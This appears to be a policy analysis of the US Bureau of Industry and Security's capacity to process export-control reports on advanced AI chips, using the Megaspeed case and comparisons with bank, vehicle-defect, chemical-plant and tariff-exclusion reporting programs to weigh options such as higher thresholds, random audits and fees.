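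House Democrats asked Lutnick on 19 November 2026 whether Nvidia had interfered in the Megaspeed investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. No congressional inquiry has established that Nvidia improperly influenced the case, as Outlook India reports in *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*

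Megaspeed also denies breaking the law. It says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia says it investigated the shipments in 2025 and disproved claims that chips had gone to China, although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

### The Entity List decision

The disagreement within the government became public on 13 November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He told CNBC that Treasury and the State Department had supported stronger enforcement but that "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News.

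BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies ten days later. The rule took effect as soon as the government released it for public inspection, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), so sellers had no advance notice that would have let them rush out shipments.

One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In 2024, Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

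The loan shows a limit of ownership checks, because a lender with a claim on all of a company's assets can have a lot of influence over it without owning any shares. An analyst who looked only for Chinese shareholders or parent companies, as BIS's ownership rules require, could have missed Apex.

### What was missing in the Megaspeed case

BIS knew about Megaspeed in 2024, so it had a first lead. Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, which would have put it near the top of any list of companies ranked by computing power. A monthly chip report might have drawn attention to it sooner, but the current reports cover only buyers with American headquarters, so Megaspeed's purchases would have gone through the license process instead.

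Investigators may have lacked proof that chips went to China. A report on cloud customers would not have supplied it, because it would show who uses the chips in a data center, not which chips have left. Serial numbers and repeated visits would have been more useful. In a criminal case, the lack of proof could easily justify a long investigation.

Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less proof. Megaspeed had already met with investigators by June 2025, so BIS had no obvious need to hide the investigation from the company. The Justice Department may have had other reasons to delay a listing, such as concern that a public explanation would complicate a trial. If so, that concern disappeared in the same ten days that the delay became politically embarrassing.

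The general halt in listings does not fully explain the delay either, because BIS added other companies in September and October 2025, several months after it visited Megaspeed. The Korea Times reports that the US has also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, which suggests that officials were considering more than the evidence in a single case.

Staffing could explain part of the wait before May 2025, since agents took months to request Nvidia's records and had many other cases. It doesn't explain what followed as well, because the agents had already done the interview and the visit when the Justice Department asked them to stop. Based on the public evidence, BIS mainly lacked a decision after June 2025, and more reports about compute would probably not have produced one.

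### What the listing changes

Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends US controls to more goods made abroad with American technology.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the chips that matter most. The remote access rule had already required a license to send them to Singapore or Malaysia, and the listing means BIS will presume it should deny that license. The omission mainly leaves a gap for less powerful chips.

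Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has despite the listing. After the February deadline for existing services, it will need a license to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS will have to find out whether it has complied. BIS could use another visit, customer records or help from Singapore and Malaysia, but Megaspeed has little reason to cooperate now that it is blacklisted.

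### Other chip investigations

CBS News' sources describe Megaspeed as part of a wider problem. One said there had been 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and that these were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Several sources said frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called the claim that Lutnick interfered "completely false".

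The sources are anonymous, and an agency can have good reasons to drop an investigation. But one of their examples, the investigation of the American server maker Super Micro, is easier to assess. They said BIS began it before the FBI became involved. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of Super Micro's founders and two other people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The founder denies the charges. BIS describes itself as a co-lead in the investigation, so the case shows at least that a BIS investigation could still result in charges.

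Commerce and Justice say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the current administration. If the count of 50 or 60 investigations is right and includes all six, 10 to 12 percent have led to charges so far. More charges could follow, since some of the investigations would be less than two years old.

### Record fines and thin coverage

BIS can reasonably argue that enforcement is getting stronger. Indictments rose 45 percent in 2025 and end-use checks rose by more than a quarter, and neither increase depends on one large settlement. Applied Materials accepted the maximum fine, which suggests that BIS had strong evidence and capable lawyers. Companies that never hear from a BIS agent may still improve their compliance after seeing a competitor pay $252 million.

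A single case can also cover a large part of the illegal trade. The research organization Epoch estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News. At $35,000 each, those chips would be worth $10 billion to $56 billion, and the servers in the Super Micro indictment would equal 4 to 25 percent of that value. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges, but one successful case of that size could do more against smuggling than hundreds of warning letters.

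The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of convictions for fiscal year 2025 includes 63 people and companies, 28 of them convicted in cases about guns, gun parts or ammunition. Two cases concerned chip design or manufacturing, and none concerned shipments of AI chips. Agents who work on gun smuggling learn little about how to investigate a data center.

Coverage is also thin. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforcement official said in a speech that there were more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, with about 150 agents and 40 analysts to monitor them. At that export volume, the 1,840 checks in 2025 would equal about one for every 17,000 exports. BIS reasonably objects to comparisons with total exports because most shipments pose little risk. But it also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, so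 nobody knows how many checks would be adequate.

Recent fines are a poor measure of BIS's current capacity, mainly because cases take years. Investigators were already demanding records from Cadence in 2021 and Applied Materials in 2022, so the fines reflect the work of people who were at BIS years ago, some of whom may have since left. If the departures of 2025 and 2026 have weakened investigations, the effect on penalties may not be visible until about 2030.

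The large settlements are good evidence that BIS can finish a few difficult cases against companies with valuable business in the United States, but much weaker evidence that it could act on dozens of reports about little-known cloud companies abroad. Acting on those reports would depend more on analysts, foreign cooperation and quick Entity List decisions than on the ability to negotiate a large fine.

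### The inspector general's evaluation

Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced computing chips on 20 November 2026, three days after the joint statement on Megaspeed and three days before the listing. The office can examine records that the public cannot see, so it could check whether managers closed chip investigations without a good reason. One way would be to compare the leads and cases in BIS's enforcement system with the decisions that followed.

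The chip evaluation may take a long time. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General began its audit of the Russia controls in November 2023 and published it in May 2026. At the same pace, the chip evaluation would appear in the spring of 2029, after most of the first decisions under the remote access rule. A narrower evaluation could be much faster.

The inspector general also cannot order BIS to change anything. BIS rejected two of the six recommendations in the Russia audit, and the auditors had to ask it to reconsider one of them. Before it settles the bureau's 2027 budget, Congress could add pressure by asking for interim findings, including how long each chip case waited between a staff recommendation and a decision by senior officials.

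## What happens when an agency cannot process the reports it receives

Compute reports are too new to show how BIS will handle them, but auditors have studied four older programs in which an agency received more filings than it could process. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, carmakers report signs of defects to the highway safety agency, and chemical plants submitted security plans to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). BIS ran the fourth program, deciding requests for exclusion from steel and aluminum tariffs.

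### Suspicious activity reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with roughly 300 employees, collects reports from banks and other financial companies. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. It must also file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. In fiscal year 2023 FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports. The suspicious activity reports alone came to about 15,000 per employee.

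FinCEN stores suspicious activity reports in a database that federal investigators and many police forces can search, and does not try to read them all. No good official figure exists for the share of reports that anyone uses. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that investigators had followed up on a median of about 4 percent of reports. The true share is probably higher, because the institute's members would like to file fewer reports and an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank.

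GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports filed in FinCEN's portal from 2014 through 2023. Much of the volume comes from the $10,000 reporting threshold, which has not changed since the 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at that level banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports every year since 2014.

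A report that nobody reads when it arrives can still be useful later. Its importance may become clear only when an investigator takes an interest in a company and searches for everything banks have filed on it. GAO estimated from a survey that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But GAO also found that agencies without direct access to the database may not know the reports exist.

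The Internal Revenue Service says that in recent years, more than 80 percent of its criminal investigations that led to a recommendation to prosecute had a main suspect with a related bank report on file. This is weaker evidence of the reports' usefulness than it seems, because a restaurant owner who deposits a lot of cash, for example, will have reports on file whether or not they helped anyone catch him.

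The argument for keeping unread reports applies only partly to compute reports. Prosecutors can use a five-year-old bank report to convict a money launderer, and BIS could likewise use an old chip report to support a fine or an Entity List decision. But a three-month training run would be long over by the time BIS read an old report about it.

Congress required banks to report suspicious activity for decades without requiring anyone to measure what the reports achieved, and banks have complained that they rarely learn whether their reports were useful. A law passed in 2021 therefore required FinCEN to give banks more feedback and the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how investigators use the reports. GAO found in 2022 that the department needed to involve its own statistical experts to produce sound figures.

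### The "crying wolf" model

Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to report money laundering, but a bank that reports an honest customer only has to do some paperwork. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models these incentives and concludes that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so more reports can give the government less information.

A simplified version shows how this works. A bank that wants to minimize its costs will report a transaction if

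p × q × F > c,

where p is the probability, in the bank's judgment, that the transaction is money laundering, q is the chance that the authorities later discover laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. The bank therefore reports everything for which p is greater than c / (q × F). As the fine rises, this cutoff falls toward zero.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions that each have a 50 percent chance of being money laundering, 20,000 with a 2 percent chance and 900,000 with a 0.05 percent chance. A report costs $100 to file, and the authorities discover 10 percent of unreported laundering. The agency can investigate 1,000 reports and has to choose them at random.

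| Fine | Bank's cutoff | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 21,000 | 900 | 43 |
| $10 million | 0.01% | 921,000 | 1,350 | 1 or 2 |

With the largest fine for failing to report, the bank reports every transaction, including every case of laundering, and the agency finds almost none of the laundering. An agency that receives a list of all transactions knows no more about which ones to investigate than if it had received nothing. The bank also has little reason to study its customers, since it will report them whatever it learns.

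The result depends heavily on assuming that the agency has to choose reports at random. Real reports contain amounts, names and a written explanation of the bank's suspicion. If the agency could use these to pick out the 1,000 most suspicious transactions, it would find about 500 cases whichever of the three fines applied. The result is therefore most worrying where reports look alike or nobody has the time or software to rank them.

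Takáts argues that the empirical evidence is consistent with his model. A later study from Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), gives some reason for doubt. It compared the reports that banks filed before and after inspections with those of other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the "crying wolf" argument would suggest.

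An inspection differs from a fine, however, because an inspector can see whether a bank investigates its customers properly, while a fine for missed reports penalizes only the failure to report. The Italian result is also consistent with some dilution, since the number of good reports can rise while their share of the total falls. But it does show that pressure on filers does not necessarily make their reports useless.

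### Early-warning reports from carmakers

Congress required carmakers in 2000 to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) early warning of possible defects, after investigators had linked roughly 100 deaths to defective Firestone tires, many of them on Ford vehicles. Every quarter, carmakers report deaths and injuries blamed on their vehicles, along with totals of warranty claims, complaints and similar data. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which had about 50 employees in 2014, looks for patterns in these reports and in complaints from drivers.

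General Motors (GM) began recalling cars in February 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could shut down the engine while the car was moving and disable the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General linked the switch to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

NHTSA first considered the failure of air bags to deploy in GM cars as a possible safety problem in 2007, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*, but decided not to investigate. The agency also had a report that year in which a Wisconsin state trooper linked the position of the ignition switch in a fatal crash to air bags that had not opened. Nobody at the agency put the two together. GM deserves much of the blame, since some of its engineers had known about the switch for years,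 but NHTSA set up its early-warning system partly because carmakers are slow to admit defects.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) gives several reasons the office missed such patterns. Carmakers sorted their data into 24 broad categories, although an average car has more than 15,000 parts, and had a lot of freedom in choosing the category. One employee did the first screening of drivers' complaints, about 330 a day, and passed on roughly a tenth of them. A full eight-hour day of screening would allow less than a minute and a half per complaint.

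The office also set a high bar for opening an investigation. It emphasized issues likely to end in a recall, the DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate, so staff did much of the investigating before formally opening a case. A small office has good reason to favor cases it can win, but a defect whose cause is still unclear, like that of the air bags in 2007, will look like a poor case at that stage even if it is deadly.

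NHTSA also had trouble noticing what carmakers left out. Honda, one of the largest companies in the program, failed to report 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million for this and for leaving out warranty data.

NHTSA was slow to fix these problems. The auditors made 17 recommendations in 2015, and later that year Congress offered the agency extra money if it carried them out. In a follow-up on an earlier audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA's defect investigation office had written a training plan for its investigators after 2011 but never put it into effect. In 2023 the inspector general was still criticizing the defect investigation office for missing its own deadlines for investigations.

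### Security plans for chemical plants

In 2007 DHS issued rules to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that hold them. A plant with enough of certain chemicals had to describe them to DHS. If DHS judged the risk high, the plant had to write a security plan, wait for DHS to approve it, carry it out, and undergo an inspection. The office in charge had roughly 250 positions.

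Six years later, in November 2013, DHS had approved 362 plans, about 8 percent of the regulated plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2014). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) had estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to approve the roughly 3,120 plans then waiting, at the 30 to 40 a month the department expected. The estimate did not include the later inspections.

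The delay left plants unsure whether the fences and cameras they were buying would satisfy DHS. There is no evidence that the delay led to an attack. The worst accident of the period was an explosion in April 2013 at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, which killed 15 people. DHS would have missed this depot even without a backlog, because the depot had never filed with DHS, which did not know that it held enough ammonium nitrate to fall under the rules.

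DHS then cut the backlog much faster than GAO had projected. By April 2015 it had approved 1,727 plans, which implies about 80 approvals a month since November 2013, at least twice the earlier rate. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog, GAO's figures in July 2015 suggested that DHS would clear the approval backlog the following year.

DHS achieved this partly by forming teams whose members reviewed different parts of a plan at the same time. Previously, experts had reviewed each plan one after another, which caused bottlenecks. Simultaneous review shortens the wait for each plan, but it raises the number of plans finished each month only if it also removes a bottleneck or saves repeated work. Nobody can say how much the change helped because, as GAO noted, DHS had not collected data on the old process. DHS also shifted staff and simplified its inspections.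 The number of regulated plants fell too, as some removed the chemicals that had made them a target. Congress created a faster approval route for lower-risk plants in December 2014, too late to explain most of the improvement.

Approving plans was also easier than checking that plants followed them. By the time of GAO's 2015 report, DHS had inspected only 83 plants for compliance with their approved plans, and nearly half were not fully complying. GAO also estimated from a sample of filings that about 44 percent of plants reporting chemicals that could form a toxic cloud had misreported how far the cloud could travel. DHS used that distance to decide which plants were high-risk. It had therefore sped up approvals before it knew how reliable the filings behind them were.

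### BIS and the steel and aluminum tariffs

The tariff program is the most useful comparison because BIS ran it. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on many steel imports and 10 percent on many aluminum imports. An American company could ask BIS to exclude a product from the tariffs if American producers could not supply it in time, in sufficient quantity or at the right quality. Each product needed its own request, and producers could object to it.

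BIS expected 4,500 requests. It had received almost 79,000 by early March 2019, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *One Year Later* (2019), and 106,155 by that November, nearly 24 times its estimate. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) attributes part of the error to the president having given Commerce only ten days to set up the process. Commerce assigned staff according to the low estimate and used an existing website for public comments, from which employees had to download each request by hand.

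Commerce missed its deadlines in 79 percent of the decisions it made by November 2019 on requests for exclusions from Section 232 tariffs. It took more than a year to decide 841 requests, and about 28,000 were still undecided. Requests that drew an objection took the longest because the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce, had to evaluate them before BIS decided. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) reports that these requests took an average of 270 days, compared with a limit of 106.

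Some of the delay came from BIS's own choices and mistakes. In July 2018 it suspended almost 7,000 requests for about seven weeks to let companies answer objections, which made the process fairer but lengthened the queue. GAO also found 393 requests from 2018 that BIS had not processed on arrival and still had not decided in October 2019, although BIS had handled others submitted months later.

At the existing pace, the International Trade Administration would have needed almost three years to clear its queue of requests that had drawn objections. It finished about 1,300 evaluations a month and received about 1,100 new cases, which would have reduced the queue by about 200 a month. At the end of 2019, 6,943 requests were waiting.

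Commerce then changed the process. BIS hired 12 contractors, and the International Trade Administration paid for 51 research analysts and two specialists. Customs officials wrote software that could check the product codes on thousands of requests in a few hours. Commerce opened a purpose-built website in June 2019 and stopped evaluating requests that nobody objected to. It also exempted 123 product categories, though it later found an error in its analysis and planned to withdraw 30 of them. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) shows impressive results, given that Commerce was receiving requests faster than before.

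| Measure | Old website, March 2018 to June 2019 | New website, June 2019 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests submitted | 106,155 | 218,129 |
| Rejected for errors | 18% | 10% |
| Decided on time | 21% | 83% |
| Decided on time, no objection | 25% | 92% |
| Decided on time, with an objection | 4% | 64% |

Much of the improvement came from requests that no longer needed much judgment, because BIS could normally approve a request when no American producer objected. In 2021, more than a third of contested requests were still late.

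Faster decisions also did not make the information behind them more reliable. Commerce relied on what importers and producers wrote in their forms. Officials told GAO that it would be inappropriate to tell companies how much metal they needed, and that they lacked the resources to check. The inspector general examined 115 contested requests and found 47 in which the International Trade Administration (ITA) had recommended denial even though the objecting producer's information was missing or incomplete. ITA staff were not allowed to contact the companies and ask. The auditors chose 15 of the 115 cases deliberately, so the proportion does not apply exactly to all requests. One importer said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs after BIS denied two requests, although it was unclear whether the American supplier could make the product to the required standard.

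BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation managed the exclusion process. The same office analyzes trade data and the country's industrial base, so it would probably have handled the quarterly reports on training runs that BIS proposed in September 2024. By the time the president ended the exclusion process in February 2025, the office had learned how to receive hundreds of thousands of forms but had much less practice checking whether they were true.

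### Over-reporting

Compute reports could overwhelm BIS even if a few large companies file most of them, because the number of filings depends on how many events a company has to report and how finely the rule divides them. Five companies submitted 21,717 of the steel tariff requests that BIS accepted, or 29 percent, an average of more than 4,300 each.

Training runs above 10^26 operations are rare, so the September 2024 proposal would have produced few reports even if companies filed when in doubt. Sellers also have little opportunity for "crying wolf" in the monthly chip reports, because they know whether they have shipped chips to Malaysia and do not have to judge how suspicious the buyer is. The January 2024 cloud proposal carried a much greater risk of false alarms, because its "could result" wording would have encouraged providers to report large rentals of every kind. As the earlier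 calculation for a million cloud customers shows, false alarms could quickly use up the bureau's analysts' time.

License applications under the remote access rule are a less obvious case. Suppose a seller wants to ship 2,000 chips at $35,000 each, a sale of $70 million. The maximum administrative fine is twice that, or $140 million. If the seller thinks BIS has a 10 percent chance of discovering a violation, the expected fine for selling without a required license is $14 million. If an application costs $10,000 to prepare, the seller would apply even if it thought there was only a 0.07 percent chance that the sale needed a license.

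But waiting for a license also costs money. If the delay costs the seller 1 percent of the sale, or $700,000, the seller will apply only when it puts the chance at about 5 percent or more. Slow licensing therefore discourages precautionary applications, but it also gives sellers a reason to avoid asking questions whose answers might require them to apply. If BIS processed applications much faster without clarifying the rule, it could receive more unnecessary ones.

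Reports could also multiply because the BIS threshold is fixed, much as bank reports did with inflation. As chips become faster, fewer are needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP, so a smaller data center can trigger the license requirement. The bank threshold lost most of its real value over about 50 years, while the number of chips needed to reach the BIS threshold more than halved between Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200.

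### Late decisions

Late decisions are a problem for license applications, including those from data centers that already serve Chinese companies, because the agency has to decide on each one. The monthly chip reports hardly raise this problem because they do not require an answer.

With tariffs, BIS could treat silence as a sign that a request was harmless, because American steelmakers watched the website and objected when a request threatened their sales. BIS cannot simply do the same with license applications, which are confidential and normally hidden from an exporter's competitors. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can object, but they have limited staff too, so silence from a department may only mean that nobody there had time to read the application.

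Two of the other lessons apply better to BIS. It could let reviewers examine different parts of an application at the same time, as DHS did, and it could use software to reject impossible entries before an officer sees them. The pattern in the tariff program suggests that these changes would mostly speed up the easy cases. Somebody would still have to make a difficult decision about an application from a Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer.

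### Warnings missed in data already held

The ignition-switch case is probably the best guide to what could go wrong with the monthly chip reports. There should be few enough reports for one person to read, which may be part of the danger, because BIS may assign only one person. An official who reads a report of 5,000 chips in Johor will see an ordinary shipment to an American company. The report may look alarming only to somebody who also knows that a Chinese developer has just moved its engineers to the same site.

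An agency can also miss a problem because the reports leave out important details. NHTSA's 24 categories were too broad to identify a faulty ignition switch. BIS will receive much better information, including the exact product and quantity, but even a careful reader could not tell from the reports who later rents the chips, which matters most.

Drivers complained to NHTSA when their cars failed, so the agency had a source of warnings that did not depend on the carmakers. But a data center's Chinese customer has no reason to complain to BIS if it gets the computing power it paid for, so BIS would have to rely on rival companies, employees or intelligence agencies for a similar check.

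### Filing as a formality

A company may come to treat filing a report as the end of its responsibility. In 2020 journalists who examined more than 2,000 leaked suspicious activity reports found that large banks had often continued to move money for customers they had reported. The banks had done what the reporting rules required, and few of the reports had led the government to intervene.

The yearly certifications in the January 2024 cloud proposal would be especially vulnerable, because a provider would describe how it verifies customers and its compliance staff could copy most of the text after the first year. The notices for commercial recommender systems carry a similar risk, because BIS cannot tell from a notice alone whether it is true. The tariff forms included a reminder that false statements are a crime, but Commerce still did not know whether companies needed the amounts they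 requested.

BIS can check reports more easily because it has few filers. GAO could not check every chemical plant, so it estimated the errors from a sample. BIS could examine all 15 companies that it expected to report training runs, and it could compare a chip seller's reports with the seller's invoices. Companies would find it harder to treat reporting as a formality if officials asked for such documents.

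### Weaker deterrence

If companies learn that nobody reads their reports, they may file carelessly or stop disclosing awkward facts. This is plausible, but the audits contain little direct evidence for it. Honda blamed its missing reports on data-entry and coding errors, which could have been honest mistakes that better oversight would have caught sooner. The strongest support comes from the Italian study by Gara and colleagues, which found that banks reported more after inspectors had visited.

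The effect could be fast among companies that file compute reports, because a chip seller files every month and its lawyers also advise its competitors. Within a year, these lawyers will have a good idea of whether BIS asks questions about the reports. By comparison, a small plant that files with DHS once may never find out how carefully officials read its form.

Large companies also have more to lose from a false report than a shell company does, and BIS can find them. The audits therefore give more reason to worry about incomplete reports from honest companies than about lies from the largest filers. Smugglers are more likely to file nothing, as with the depot in Texas, so BIS will not find them by reading reports.

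## Ways to fit the reporting duty to the capacity

BIS could collect less information, make reports easier to check, or find more people and money to check them. It could change most of the reports by amending its own rules. A new or changed form usually also needs approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes several months because the public has two chances to comment.

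| Option | Step it relieves | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher license threshold | Deciding | BIS can amend the rule; comments close on 19 January 2027 |
| Reports on exceptions only | Receiving and analyzing | Not in force; BIS could amend the monthly reporting rule |
| Records that companies keep | Receiving and analyzing | In force for checks on data center customers |
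| Standard format and company identifiers | Analyzing | BIS can add them to its forms |
| Random audits | Analyzing | BIS can already demand companies' records |
| Fees | Deciding | The law bars fees on license applications |
| Higher pay for specialists | Analyzing and deciding | Available if officials outside BIS approve |
| Borrowed experts | Analyzing | Available under existing law |
| Whistleblower rewards | Analyzing and enforcing | The Senate has passed a bill; the House had not by June 2026 |

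### Higher thresholds

WilmerHale calls the remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP notably low. Five of Nvidia's GB200 server racks, with 72 chips each, exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, according to The National Law Review.

Nobody has published how many data centers fall between those two figures. If doubling the threshold halved the number of data centers above it, raising it to 26,900,000 TPP would cut applications by about 55 percent. The 200 applications in the earlier hypothetical would fall to about 89, saving reviewers about 4,400 hours at 40 hours per application.

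The real saving would probably be smaller, because BIS also reads an older rule as requiring a license when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, regardless of the new threshold.

The main objection is that Chinese developers could rent much more computing power without a license. Training DeepSeek's V3 model would take about ten weeks on 1,700 H800s, compared with more than five months on 750. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring a brief written notice, instead of a license application, for services between the two thresholds. An official could read a notice in an hour or two and, if the customer looked dangerous, tell the data center that it needed a license.

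Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for public comment. Stating clearly whether unrelated customers' computing power should be combined might reduce applications as much as raising the threshold would.

### Reports on exceptions only

BIS could ask companies to report only unusual events, such as a change in where chips are going or a buyer that won't identify its owners. If 10 percent of 600 quarterly reports described something unusual, BIS would receive 60 reports instead of 600. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement Compliance Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS* describes a similar BIS plan for licensing, which would widen a license exception for trusted partners so that staff could concentrate on riskier transactions.

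If companies reported only unusual activity, missing reports would be hard to notice, and a vague definition of "unusual" would again lead companies to report too much (the "crying wolf" problem). BIS could define exceptions by facts that require little judgment, such as a rental of more than 750 H100s for 30 days by a customer whose ultimate parent is unknown. It could also ask each company for a yearly total and compare that with shipping records.

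This option suits cloud customers better than chip shipments, because there are probably few enough monthly chip reports for BIS to keep them all.

### Records that companies keep

The remote access rule already divides information between BIS and the companies. BIS receives the monthly chip reports and the recommender notices, while the companies keep the much larger set of records about who rents computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a seller must obtain information about a foreign data center's customer checks and "be able to provide" it.

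Suppose the rule covers 300 foreign data centers with 500 customers each. If BIS received all 150,000 customer records and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 14 people for a year. If it instead requested the records of 30 data centers and spent 40 hours on each set, the work would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year. BIS would also request these records from chip sellers, which have more to lose from a fine or a ban than a data center company with no American assets.

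The drawback is that BIS can't search records it doesn't have. Two data centers might each rent 600 H100s, a number below the threshold, to the same Chinese developer. If their networks let the developer use the 1,200 chips together, the service would need a license. But the data centers may have bought their chips from different sellers, so nobody would see both customer lists. BIS could solve much of this by requiring companies to submit a short index of customers from restricted countries, with each customer's name and TPP, and letting them keep the contracts and identity documents.

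Companies could also lose or alter records before BIS asks for them, though the export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. To discourage changes, BIS could have each company file a cryptographic hash of its records every quarter. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file produces a different code. An official could later recompute the hash and compare it with the one filed to check that the records hadn't changed, but this wouldn't show that they were accurate in the first place.

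BIS has also shifted some checking to outsiders. Its rule on H200-class chips for China, published in the Federal Register (2026), relies partly on independent testing of the chips.

### Standard formats and company identifiers

A standard format would save BIS a modest amount of copying. If 600 reports a quarter arrived as letters or PDF files and each took half an hour to enter by hand, the work would occupy about two-thirds of one person's time. A spreadsheet with fixed columns, which companies could fill in from their sales records, would be enough to avoid this.

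Common company identifiers could save more time because identifying a company slows analysts down. According to Mondaq's *BIS Publishes 50% 'Affiliates Rule'* (2025), BIS said its old approach to the Entity List required "substantial efforts" to deal with listed companies' evasive tactics, which included setting up new foreign companies.

BIS could ask for the Legal Entity Identifier of every buyer, cloud customer and ultimate parent. Regulators introduced this 20-character code after the 2008 financial crisis to tell which companies were on each side of a trade. The organizations that issue the codes check companies against official registers and collect information about their parents. If identifying the companies in a report normally took five hours, and the codes cut this to one hour for half of the reports, the average would fall to three hours.

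A company that wants to hide its owners can choose not to get a code, or leave out its parent. The parent records also follow accounting rules on control, so they would probably miss two listed Chinese companies that each owned 25 percent of a customer. But most customers are not hiding anything, and codes would let analysts clear them quickly. BIS could then give priority to large customers without a code.

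### Random audits

BIS could check a random sample of reports thoroughly and give the rest only automated checks. Suppose it selects a fixed share of companies each quarter, regardless of whom it chose before. The chance of catching a company that repeats the same false entry in every report is

1 − (1 − a × d)^n,

where a is the share of companies it audits each quarter, d is the chance that an audit detects the false entry and n is the number of quarters. If BIS audits 5 percent of companies a quarter and every audit works, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent.

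| Share audited each quarter | Caught within two years, if every audit works | Caught within two years, if half of audits work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 18% |
| 10% | 57% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% | 57% |

With 200 companies and 40 hours per audit, auditing 5 percent of the companies each quarter would take 400 hours, about one person's time. Auditing 20 percent would take nearly four people, and auditing all of them would take 18.

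At the 5 percent rate, BIS would take an average of 20 quarters, or five years, to reach a particular company, which is as long as the usual deadline for seeking a civil penalty. Such a low rate is therefore a poor way to catch any one company, but it could still deter companies that have a lot to lose. In the earlier example of a $70 million sale, a 34 percent chance of the maximum $140 million fine would be an expected cost of about $48 million, but close to nothing for a shell company with no assets.

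Deterrence is important to the Bureau of Industry and Security because it is so small. One of its enforcement officials said in a speech that there was no way to protect American technology "through investigation alone".

Random selection also lets BIS estimate how many reports are wrong, which it cannot do by checking only suspicious companies. If 3 of 60 random audits found serious errors, the estimated rate of serious errors would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent.

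Random audits would take up agents' time on honest companies when they could be pursuing suspicious ones. BIS could limit the waste by auditing the largest filers every year, following up on clear warning signs, and choosing only perhaps a quarter of its audits at random. To find undisclosed customers, an audit would have to cover a data center's rental records as well as the seller's invoices.

### Fees on applicants

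An application fee could pay for faster license decisions. Hiring the 12 additional people suggested earlier would cost about $3.7 million a year. BIS could cover that by charging about $121 per application, assuming it processes as many as the 30,500 it did in 2025. The fee would be negligible for a company selling $70 million of chips.

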